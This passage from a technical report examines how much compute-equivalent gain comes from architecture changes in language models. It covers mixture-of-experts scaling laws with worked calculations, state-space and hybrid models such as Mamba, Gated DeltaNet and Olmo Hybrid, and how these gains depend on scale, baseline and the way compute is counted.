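*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2026, tested complete recipes at larger scale. The models were trained with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP using public recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. On an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, six years of changes to the model and optimizer improved scores as much as using 3.7 times the compute, or about 1.24 times a year. Better training text helped more. All the recipes used transformers, so the result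 supports the finding that changes since the transformer have given modest gains, at least in small runs. Some of the changes were designed to keep very large runs stable, a benefit that an experiment this small barely measures.

### Rankings that change with scale

Before these attempts to measure the gains, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) showed that the best architecture at one size may not be the best at another. The researchers, at Google and DeepMind, trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text for the same number of steps.

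The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49), although it used slightly more compute per step. Performer, which approximates attention to reduce the compute needed for long texts, fell further behind as it grew. Going from the "base" to the "large" size reduced its loss by about 3 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for the ordinary transformer. Of the ten architectures, the ordinary transformer improved fastest with compute, though others beat it at some sizes.

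The slopes are rough because each is a straight line through four or five models. All models also trained for the same number of steps, so none of the architectures had its best split between parameters and data. The researchers warn, too, that they scaled their largest mixture-of-experts model badly. But the reversals are hard to dismiss, and they mean that researchers who rely on a small experiment can pick the wrong architecture.

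The same study gives a reason not to equate a gain in loss with a gain in ability. Three of its models had a loss of 1.61. After fine-tuning, they had very different scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests:

| Model | Loss | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, large | 1.61 | 86.4 |
| Funnel Transformer, largest | 1.61 | 79.8 |
| MLP-Mixer, largest | 1.61 | 57.3 |

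Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers, and MLP-Mixer replaces attention in the part of the model that reads the input. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that swapping a transformer for Mamba barely changed the relationship between loss on general text and loss on benchmark answers. Tay and colleagues' results suggest that this does not hold for every architecture. A compute-equivalent gain measured in loss could therefore be much too high for an architecture that does worse on benchmarks than its loss predicts.

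### The choice of baseline

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year but never changes the design. Its compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because larger models benefit more from using a transformer instead of an LSTM. Its gain over ordinary dense transformers stays at 2, the constant value they assume for mixture-of-experts. Both measurements are correct, but only the second shows no progress, which reflects the unchanged design.

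The estimate also depends on the level of performance chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to recognize images with 60 per cent accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 88 per cent accuracy, close to the best result at the time, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 20 days.

All this makes effective compute a less solid quantity than it appears. Multiplying training compute by a gain works only if the gain is the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the simple product is the wrong model and sketches an extreme alternative:

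capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. Better methods help only until A reaches T. After that, progress requires more compute.

The difference affects forecasts of how much models below a fixed compute cutoff will improve. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. The gain from 2017 to 2025 was about 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did historically, but 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer. Forethought infers that a cap on training compute would hold back capability for longer than the usual estimates imply.

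The inference is reasonable for a very low cap but weaker for a cutoff at 10²⁵ FLOP, where a developer can already use methods that need scale. It also assumes that the gains come mostly from architecture and scaling rules. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by growing gains from old methods but could be due to better data. A cap also might not stop researchers from finding new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that about half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. However, not all of the original experiments for those methods showed that they work at large scale.

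## What do mixture-of-experts models get from the same compute?

A mixture-of-experts model usually reaches a given loss with less compute than a dense transformer. Published estimates of its compute-equivalent gain range from under 2 to over 10. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers built the experts and how much compute they used. There is little evidence about the gain at the scale of today's largest models.

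### How routing works

Each transformer layer has an attention mechanism and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts replace the feed-forward network in some or all layers.

A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers. The router holds one learned list of weights per expert and multiplies it with the token's numbers to get a score, s, for each expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into shares that sum to one:

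share of expert i = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over the k chosen experts)

The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by these shares. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first gets a share of 0.73 and the second gets 0.27. The software doesn't run the other two on that token or adjust them for it in the backward pass. Training compute therefore scales with the number of active parameters, and an extra expert adds only the tiny amount of compute needed to score it.

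The model still has to store every expert, because the next token may use different ones. Different tokens train different experts, so the model can hold far more information than it uses on any one token. Without a penalty for uneven use, routers tend to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add one.

*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 2,000 training runs, found that the gain comes from the extra stored parameters. Splitting a feed-forward network into smaller pieces while keeping them all active made the model worse. When inactive experts were added at the same compute per token, the model got better, and it kept improving until the expert parameters outnumbered the active ones by 128 to 1.

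The 6ND rule leaves out attention compute, which can be large for small mixture-of-experts models. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested designs that read 8,192 tokens at a time. Training them took 7 to 17 FLOP per active parameter for each token, rather than the 6 that the rule assumes. Models with similar compute per token can also differ widely in size. Three of the designs used nearly the same compute per token but had between 5.3 and 10 billion total parameters.

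### Why the first law underrated experts

Clark and colleagues published an early scaling law for these models in 2022. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, give it as

L = a × Ê^δ × N^(α + γ ln Ê)

N is the number of active parameters, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off when the number is very large. Rearranging the formula shows that experts multiply the loss by Ê^(δ + γ ln N). Because δ is negative and γ is positive, the exponent moves towards zero as the model grows, and experts stop helping at N = e^(−δ/γ). Clark and colleagues concluded that routing saves compute only up to a certain model size.

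Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, but mixture-of-experts models need more. Under Ludziejewski and colleagues' scaling law, the best dense model for 10²⁰ FLOP has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens. With 32 experts per layer, the best model for the same compute has 0.67 billion active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found the same tendency and attribute Clark and colleagues' result to undertrained mixture-of-experts models.

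Experiments by Li and colleagues fit this explanation. Their mixture-of-experts models performed worse than dense ones at 10 and 20 million active parameters but generally performed better from 50 million upwards. When the researchers trained the two smallest sizes on 20 and 5 times as much data, the results resembled those at 50 million.

### From under twofold to over sevenfold

Ludziejewski and colleagues added the amount of training data as a variable in Clark and colleagues' scaling law and fitted the new law to more than 280 models. In their example, a mixture-of-experts model needs 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the best dense model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP. This is 40 per cent less compute, or a 1.7-fold gain in compute efficiency.

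Tian and colleagues, at Ant Group, report a much larger gain. They trained over 300 models and measured the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model, which they call efficiency leverage (EL). They then tested their scaling law on a larger model, Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters but only 0.85 billion active, by training it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta used about a seventh of the dense model's compute. The two losses ended about 0.01 apart, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a wide set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model.

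Their law is

EL = Â^(a + d × log C + β × log G + γ × (log G)²)

C is training compute. Â is the share of experts active for each token plus 0.0163, a constant that stops the gain from growing without limit as the share shrinks. G is granularity, defined as twice the width of the model divided by the width of an expert. An ordinary feed-forward network is four times as wide as the model, so a full-size expert has G = 0.5, while an expert with G = 12 is a twenty-fourth as wide. The fitted constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167. Base-10 logarithms for C and base-2 logarithms for G reproduce the published result. For a design like Ling-mini-beta's, with 3.1 per cent of experts active and G = 12, at 10²² FLOP:

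Â = 0.031 + 0.0163 ≈ 0.0473

exponent = 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 − 0.117 × 3.585 + 0.0167 × 3.585² ≈ −0.649

EL = 0.0473^(−0.649) ≈ 7.2

The same calculation for other budgets and expert sizes, still with 3.1 per cent active, gives:

| Expert size | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size (G = 0.5) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| A quarter as wide (G = 2) | 3.3 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| A twenty-fourth as wide (G = 12) | 4.6 | 7.2 | 14.5 |

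Expert size and compute budget together seem to explain most of the difference between a 1.7-fold and a 7-fold gain. Ludziejewski and colleagues used at most 32 full-size experts and sent each token to one of them. For that design at 10²⁰ FLOP, the Ant Group law gives a 1.6-fold gain, close to the 1.7-fold gain they found. The match may be partly luck, because Tian and colleagues tested granularities only from 2 to 16.

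The last column is much less reliable because the law was fitted to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and 10²⁵ FLOP is more than 30,000 times the largest of them.

The gain also depends on which dense model is used for comparison. The dense model here had 6.1 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which is a lot for its size. By the refitted Chinchilla constants, a dense model with about 14 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with a third less compute, which would cut Ling-mini-beta's gain from about 7 times to about 5. But Ling-mini-beta was even further from its own best split of compute between parameters and tokens, so the gain could be higher or lower than 7 if both models used their best splits.

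An earlier study by Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) reported gains above 10. Tian and colleagues think those gains were higher partly because the study's models activated a smaller share of their experts. The study also used the same training settings for every run, which may have put some models at a disadvantage.

Other results seem to conflict only because the researchers held different things fixed. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran 446 experiments at Tencent for *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* and found that loss is lowest with 20 to 43 per cent of the parameters active, whereas Tian and colleagues found that fewer is always better. Zhao and colleagues kept the total size fixed, so activating more parameters meant using more compute. Once they accounted for that extra compute, their recommended share fell to between 5 and 9 per cent. The researchers do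 disagree about smaller design choices, such as whether to keep one expert always active. Zhao's and Tian's groups find that this helps, while Li and colleagues find that it doesn't.

### Does the gain grow with compute?

The gain from experts grows with compute only if experts give the scaling law a larger exponent. In the Ant Group law, the gain grows slowly. For the Ling design, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.0473^(−0.0761), or 1.26, which corresponds to an exponent about a tenth larger than the dense model's. Ludziejewski and colleagues also let the exponents depend on the number of experts, and their estimated savings rise with the compute budget.

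By contrast, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found that, within the tested range, activating a smaller share of a model's parameters lowered the loss at every compute budget. The paper fitted a scaling law to models at Amazon with up to 79 billion parameters. The law uses the same exponents for model size and data whatever share of the parameters is active, and adds separate terms for that share.

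One of the added terms is a penalty of 0.183 / r^0.125, where r is the active share of parameters. It is 0.20 when half the parameters are active and 0.27 when 5 per cent are, and neither a larger model nor more data reduces it. The benefit of extra stored parameters shrinks as models grow, so the penalty eventually offsets it. If experts are a quarter of full width and each budget is split optimally between parameters and tokens, the published coefficients imply that a model with 5 per cent active has about a 4-fold advantage over one with half active at 10²⁰ FLOP. The advantage falls to about 3-fold at 10²² and 2-fold at 10²⁵.

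This is not strong evidence that the gain shrinks. Sarkar and colleagues report that their data don't determine most of the coefficients individually, including those of the penalty, because a change in one can offset a change in another. The two laws also predict opposite trends outside their own experiments, though each fits those experiments well, so a figure such as 14.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP depends heavily on the formula.

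*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives the same scaling exponents as for dense networks when N counts active parameters, with routing adding only a smaller term. These are worst-case bounds on a simplified model, and experts that specialize well could do better, so theory doesn't settle the question.

### Memory and fresh data

A FLOP count doesn't include the memory that inactive experts take up, so the best design for a given amount of compute may not fit on the available hardware. For a model that has to run within the 80 gigabytes of one Nvidia H100 chip, Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that the best number of experts is 16 at a training budget of 10²² FLOP and 8 at 10²³. At 10²⁴, a dense model is best if it has to fit on one chip, but 16 experts are best if eight chips are available.

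Mixture-of-experts models can still help when memory is tight. The same researchers used equal compute to train a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of the same total size. The mixture-of-experts models used less compute per token, so they could train on more text, and they reached a lower loss.

Moving tokens between chips to reach their experts also takes time. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the best active share under Sarkar and colleagues' scaling law was 1.5 per cent, the smallest they had tested. But on four servers, any design with less than 4 per cent active would have been too slow to use the whole budget in five days. Choosing the design to suit those servers instead lowered the predicted loss by 0.031. A developer may therefore settle for a smaller gain per FLOP than these laws allow.

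The gain also depends on having enough new text. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained each model on a fixed number of tokens but drew them from smaller and smaller sets of text, so the text repeated more often. Dense models with 80 million parameters could see the same text about 8 times with little harm. Mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to perform worse at 4 repetitions and fell behind the dense models at 32. The harm grew with total parameters, which suggests that the models used their extra parameters to memorize the training text.

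When Jha and colleagues randomly switched off much of the network during training, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions, though no method fully made up for the missing text.

### Recall gains more than reasoning

Adding experts improves some abilities more than others. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained small models to memorize phone books of invented names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could recall depended on its total parameters, however few were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model ten times that size. Extra experts helped little with finding the shortest path through an unfamiliar network of 50 points, where active parameters predicted the score better than total parameters did.

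A mixture-of-experts model can store a fact in one expert that runs only for tokens where that fact is relevant. For an idealized one-layer model, Jelassi and colleagues prove that memorizing n examples takes on the order of n parameters in a dense model, but only about √(nm) active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, where m is how many numbers represent each token. With a million examples and m = 100, that is 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But finding a path through a graph requires combining many pieces of information at once, and the layer's width limits how many it can combine. Adding experts doesn't widen the layer, and Jelassi and colleagues prove that if the layer is too narrow, no number of experts is enough to solve even a simple path problem.

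They found a similar split after training on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total parameters on questions about facts, but did worse on common sense and mathematics. That comparison favors the dense models, because a dense model of the same total size uses far more compute. Among models with equal loss, the mixture-of-experts models were better at facts and about equal at reasoning. This evidence suggests that a gain measured in loss is about right for reasoning but underestimates the gain in recall.

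*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that adding experts improved factual recall more reliably than reasoning. The team trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. More experts always lowered the training loss and improved scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, more experts helped models with few active parameters, but among models with many active parameters, scores eventually got worse as the training loss fell. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K didn't remove the pattern, and neither did taking the most common of 128 answers.

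A shortage of data is a likely cause. When the amount of text is fixed, each added expert lowers the number of tokens per total parameter, and Nakamura and colleagues found that mathematics scores peaked at about 20. They expect that more text would favour a smaller share of active parameters, even for reasoning. They found the same pattern on two programming benchmarks, but those models were trained on the same Python text four times, the point at which repetition began to hurt the performance of Jha and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models.

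Ling-mini-beta was trained on 57 tokens per total parameter and showed no general weakness in reasoning. It averaged 34.7 per cent on mathematics benchmarks, against 32.9 for the dense model. But it scored only 35.7 on BIG-Bench Hard's reasoning puzzles, against 48.0 for the dense model. So a 7-fold gain that holds on average can greatly overstate the gain for a particular ability.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

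DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 12 times as much, yet DeepSeek reports that its own base model scores higher on most benchmarks.

The mixture-of-experts design could in principle explain the whole gap. At DeepSeek-V3's compute, the Ant Group law predicts about a 13-fold gain for the Ling design. DeepSeek-V3 was also trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, close to the best ratio for reasoning in Nakamura and colleagues' much smaller models. But the 13-fold estimate comes from extrapolating the law to about 11,000 times the compute of the largest runs used to fit it.

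The two models also differ in ways other than their use of experts. DeepSeek and Meta used different training text, and DeepSeek designed its own form of attention. In post-training, DeepSeek used outputs from one of its reasoning models, and the 6ND figure excludes the compute that went into that model. DeepSeek-V3 also came out five months after Meta's model. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, five months of progress would reduce it by a factor of about 2, although better use of experts is itself part of that progress. Isolating the contribution of the experts would require training a dense model on DeepSeek's data with DeepSeek's other methods, and that model might need ten times DeepSeek-V3's compute to match it.

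## What do state-space and hybrid models get from the same compute?

Replacing most of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones seems to improve performance about as much as training the original transformer with 1.3 to 2 times the compute. That is well below the larger gains reported for mixture-of-experts models. Developers adopt hybrids largely because they run faster on long texts. Pure state-space models can also reach a lower loss than transformers, but they are much worse at retrieving details from earlier in a text, a weakness that barely affects average loss. All of these results depend on whether the FLOP count includes the computation attention uses to compare tokens, which the 6ND estimate leaves out.

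### How a fixed-size memory works

A state-space layer updates its memory with the rule

h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t

Here x_t is the layer's input for token t, and h_t is the memory after reading that token. A sets how much of the old memory remains, and B sets how much of the new token is added. Suppose the memory is a single number, A is 0.9 and B is 1. After ten more tokens, a token's contribution has shrunk to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent of its original size, and after 50 it is about half a per cent. Real layers store many numbers. Mamba also adjusts the update to each token, so it can keep a name for a long time and ignore a comma.

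A state-space model performs the same number of operations for each token, so a text twice as long takes twice the compute. Attention compares every token with itself and all earlier ones, which makes L(L + 1)/2 comparisons for a text of L tokens. That is about 34 million for 8,192 tokens and 134 million for 16,384, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

### The operations that 6ND misses

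6ND counts operations that involve parameters. When attention compares two tokens, it multiplies numbers computed from the text, so the comparison adds nothing to N. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, a study from Meta, give cost formulas that include this work. Each full-attention layer adds about 6 × width × L FLOP per token, where the width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. Their transformer has 0.97 billion parameters outside its token embeddings, 16 layers and a width of 2,048. With texts of 8,192 tokens, the cost per token is:

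parameters: 6 × 0.97 × 10⁹ ≈ 5.8 × 10⁹ FLOP

attention: 6 × 2,048 × 8,192 × 16 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁹ FLOP

Attention therefore adds 28 per cent to the 6ND figure. With texts of 2,048 tokens it would add 7 per cent, but with texts of 131,072 tokens it would take more than four times as much compute as everything else. Its share also falls as models grow. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so by the same formula attention adds 4 per cent at 8,192 tokens.

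The small transformer took 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train on 60 billion tokens. A Mamba model with 0.99 billion parameters took 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the same number of tokens, or 18 per cent less. The 6ND rule gives 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the transformer and 3.6 × 10²⁰ for Mamba, so it wrongly puts Mamba's compute higher.

Which model looks more efficient also depends on how compute is counted. After 60 billion tokens each, the transformer had a slightly lower loss than Mamba, 2.750 against 2.758. With the full 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, Mamba could train on 73 billion tokens, and its loss fell to 2.736. Mamba therefore looks slightly less efficient than the transformer under 6ND, but more efficient when every operation is counted.

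### Purely recurrent models

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* compares transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, across 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. xLSTM had a lower loss at every compute budget when the FLOP count included attention's operations.

At each budget, the best xLSTM trained on about as many tokens as the best transformer but had more parameters. On a plot of loss against model size, both designs fell close to the same line. So xLSTM's advantage seems to come mostly from the compute that its recurrent layers save, which a developer can spend on a larger model. Consistent with this, the best transformer for a given budget became much smaller as texts grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, while the best xLSTM shrank only a little.

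If that explanation is right, the advantage should be smaller in very large models trained on texts of ordinary length, where attention takes up only a few per cent of the compute. No run in the study was large enough to check this.

The set-up may also have favoured xLSTM somewhat. Both designs used a training recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM model, and part of the team works at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. The transformers used full attention in every layer, although many current models limit attention to nearby tokens in most layers. The study measured only loss, so it does not show whether an xLSTM model is equally good at specific tasks.

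### Mixing the two kinds of layer

Bae and colleagues tested two types of hybrid. One interleaves 2 attention layers with 11 Mamba layers. The other also has 13 layers, but 2 of them run attention and Mamba side by side and the other 11 use only Mamba. They also trained a "sliding-window" transformer, in which 13 of the 16 layers attend only to the most recent tokens and a few at the start of the text.

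| Design | Loss after 60 billion tokens | Loss after 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Approximate compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 2.750 | 1 |
| Mamba | 2.758 | 2.736 | 1.1 |
| Sliding-window transformer | 2.741 | 2.724 | 1.3 |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.735 | 2.716 | 1.4 |
| Hybrid, side by side | 2.728 | 2.709 | 1.5 |

The last column roughly converts the differences in loss into compute gains. Each design's two runs show how fast its loss falls with more training text, which lets us estimate the compute it would need to reach the transformer's loss of 2.750. The losses differ by less than 2 per cent, so small errors in them would change the gains noticeably.

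The sliding-window transformer achieves about three-quarters of the alternating hybrid's loss reduction. Much of a hybrid's advantage over a plain transformer can therefore come from using less full attention, whatever replaces it. The alternating hybrid's gain over a sliding-window transformer would be only about 1.1.

The gains from hybrids and from experts also don't simply multiply. After 60 billion tokens, the side-by-side hybrid's loss was 0.022 below the transformer's. When Bae and colleagues added experts to both, the gap shrank to 0.008, although the hybrid still used less compute. The comparison isn't quite even because, with experts, the transformer had 3.8 billion total parameters and the hybrid had 3.3 billion.

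They also trained models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters at five compute budgets to find the best split between model size and training text. Transformers did best with about 20 tokens per parameter. Mamba did best with larger models and less text, and the hybrids fell in between. Comparing the architectures at the same number of tokens per parameter therefore puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

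### One hybrid, two different gains

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Olmo Hybrid* with several hundred times as much compute. They started from Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced its sliding-window attention layers, which make up three-quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design. They trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

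Gated DeltaNet's memory stores values under keys. Before writing a new value, the layer looks up the value already stored under that key and moves it part of the way toward the new one. If the memory holds 3, the new value is 5 and the write strength is 0.5, the memory changes to 4. A simpler recurrent layer adds the new value to the old one, so repeated or similar keys gradually clutter the memory. A separate setting makes old entries fade.

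The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5 (1/0.65). It matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer, a gain of about 2 (1/0.51), so the gain depends on the measure. Merrill and colleagues treat a saving in tokens as an equal saving in compute. Accounting for the hybrid's slightly higher parameter count (7.0 billion against 6.8 billion) would lower the second gain to 1.9 and barely change the first.

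The hybrid also has 30 attention heads per layer instead of 32, and the team changed some minor training settings. The two models differ more in mid-training, a later stage on selected data. There, the hybrid used twice the batch size and a slightly different data mix, and the team merged the results of two runs. These later changes can't affect the token savings, which come from the main run, but they make it harder to attribute the final benchmark scores to the architecture.

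To compare the architectures under matched conditions, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on identical data. They measured each of seven sizes at five amounts of training text and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the losses. The exponents for the hybrid and the transformer were statistically indistinguishable. When the team fixed both exponents at 0.22, the coefficient B, which sets the penalty for limited data, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95 per cent intervals did not overlap. If that were the only difference, the hybrid would need fewer tokens by a factor of

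(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

The full fits project savings of 1.3-fold for a 1-billion-parameter model, 1.7-fold at 7 billion and 1.9-fold at 70 billion. The 7-billion projection is reasonably close to the 1.5-fold saving in the large run. Whether the saving grows with size is much less certain. At 10²² FLOP, the fits predict a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid, but the interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

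These results also depend on which recurrent layer the hybrid uses. On a set of easy test questions, the 1-billion-parameter transformer had an error of 0.682 bits per byte of text (lower is better), the Gated DeltaNet hybrid had 0.669, and a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers had 0.698. Bae and colleagues, however, had found that Mamba-2 hybrids did better than transformers of the same size, so no single compute-equivalent gain applies to all hybrids.

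### Why might a hybrid learn more from the same text?

Merrill and colleagues think the reason is that a fixed stack of attention layers can't solve some tasks exactly at every input length. One is following a long series of changes, such as swaps between variables in a computer program. A recurrent layer can update its memory after every change. Attention is better at looking up an old value, and a hybrid can do tasks that require both, such as following changes to a pointer and then reading the value it points to.

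They argue that a language model learns a huge number of separate tasks, starting with the most common ones. If its architecture can't express a task compactly, the model has to approximate it by memorizing many cases, which uses up parameters and training examples. An architecture that can express more tasks would then learn faster overall and have more of both left for unrelated tasks, which could explain a better MMLU score.

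The experiments support only part of this. On short artificial programs, the hybrid stayed almost perfect on the combined task at every length, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse as the programs got longer. The hybrid's result depended on an extension to Gated DeltaNet that lets a stored value change sign, as when a program repeatedly flips a switch. Without it, the hybrid's accuracy on the longest programs fell to 57 per cent. But in ordinary language modelling, Gated DeltaNet scaled about equally well with and without the extension, so the hybrids' savings may come mainly from something other than the ability to follow such changes.

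### What a fixed-size memory forgets

A recurrent layer stores much less information about earlier text than an attention layer does. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer in a model like Olmo 3 stores 512 mebibytes, while a recurrent Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 mebibyte, however long the text is. In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues reported that pure Mamba models did worse than transformers on tasks that depend on copying or recalling earlier text.

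Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, work out how much memory such recall takes. In their task, a model reads a list of pairs, such as A–6, B–3 and C–7, and then has to give the value that goes with a key. They found that Mamba converts each key to a compact code and adds the coded pairs together in its memory. Because the codes overlap slightly, looking up one value also brings back a little of all the others, and this interference builds up as the list grows. To keep errors rare, the memory has to grow according to

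memory needed ∝ number of facts × log(vocabulary size)

The memory needed grows in proportion to the number of facts and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so it doubles when the number of facts doubles or when the vocabulary grows from a thousand tokens to a million. Koren and colleagues prove that this is essentially the best any fixed-size memory can do. If the model must never fail on any possible list, their construction needs memory that grows with the square of the number of facts. The proofs cover a simplified one-layer model, but small trained Mamba models followed the predicted curve after one constant was adjusted for the full architecture.

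This weakness does not always show up in the loss. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, Mamba had a lower loss than the transformer at equal FLOP and a higher average on common benchmarks, 53.5 per cent against 52.0. But after fine-tuning on TriviaQA, the transformer scored 51.9 and Mamba 36.5. On summaries of long government reports, the transformer scored 20.6 and Mamba 13.1. Mamba was slightly ahead on SQuAD, another question-answering test, so the weakness affects some tasks far more than others.

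A few attention layers are enough to recover most of the lost performance. The alternating hybrid, with 2 attention layers out of 13, scored 51.7 on TriviaQA and 19.6 on the summaries. Bae and colleagues also tested whether the models could find a seven-digit number hidden in texts of up to 14,000 tokens. Mamba often missed numbers that were far back in the text. The transformer's accuracy dropped to nearly zero beyond 8,000 tokens, the length of the longest text it was trained on. Both hybrids could still find the number in texts of up to about 12,000 tokens.

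The attention layers can't be too few or in the wrong place. At the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, developed a variant of Gated DeltaNet in which each part of the memory fades at its own rate. They then trained models with different shares of attention layers on the same FLOP budget. *Kimi Linear* gives the results in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss:

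| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|
| None (all attention) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The hybrid was worse than the all-attention model when it had 15 recurrent layers for each attention layer. Merrill and colleagues also chose a ratio of 3 to 1 after comparing it with 1 to 1 and 7 to 1. Bae and colleagues got the lowest loss with equal numbers of Mamba and attention layers, but they recommend about 5 Mamba layers per attention layer as a compromise between loss and speed. They warn against putting an attention layer first because this made their hybrids worse than a plain transformer or Mamba model.

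The gap between perplexities of 5.77 and 5.65 is about 0.021 in loss, or 1.2 per cent. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, closing the gap would take about 1.3 times the compute, although the true exponent for these models may be different.

### Better on long texts, slightly worse on some code

Olmo Hybrid's advantage over Olmo 3 varies a lot between abilities and is largest on RULER, which tests how well a model finds and combines information in long texts. At 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scores 85.0 and Olmo 3 scores 70.9. But the released hybrid uses a newer method of adapting to long texts, which removes explicit position information from the attention layers. When Merrill and colleagues adapted the hybrid with Olmo 3's method, it scored 76.9. The architecture therefore accounts for about 6 of the 14 points, and the new method, which may suit hybrids particularly well, accounts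 for the rest. At 4,000 tokens, the released hybrid scores slightly lower than Olmo 3, at 92.2 against 95.8.

At the end of the main run, the hybrid was ahead by about 4 points on mathematics and on multiple-choice questions but behind by 2.5 points on code. A compute-equivalent gain based on code alone would have been below 1. Mid-training put the hybrid slightly ahead on code too, 32.9 against 32.1, which suggests that the earlier deficit was not a lasting limit of the architecture.

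Merrill and colleagues also used tests that weren't used to develop Olmo 3. In the final versions, the hybrid leads on MMLU-Pro (41.7 against 37.2) and on BIG-Bench Hard's reasoning puzzles (65.2 against 64.0). It trails on LBPP, a programming test (16.8 against 17.7), and on a set of generated mathematics questions (23.4 against 23.6). The last two gaps are small enough to be noise, but a 1.5-fold or 2-fold gain in training efficiency still doesn't carry over to every test.

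### Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K3

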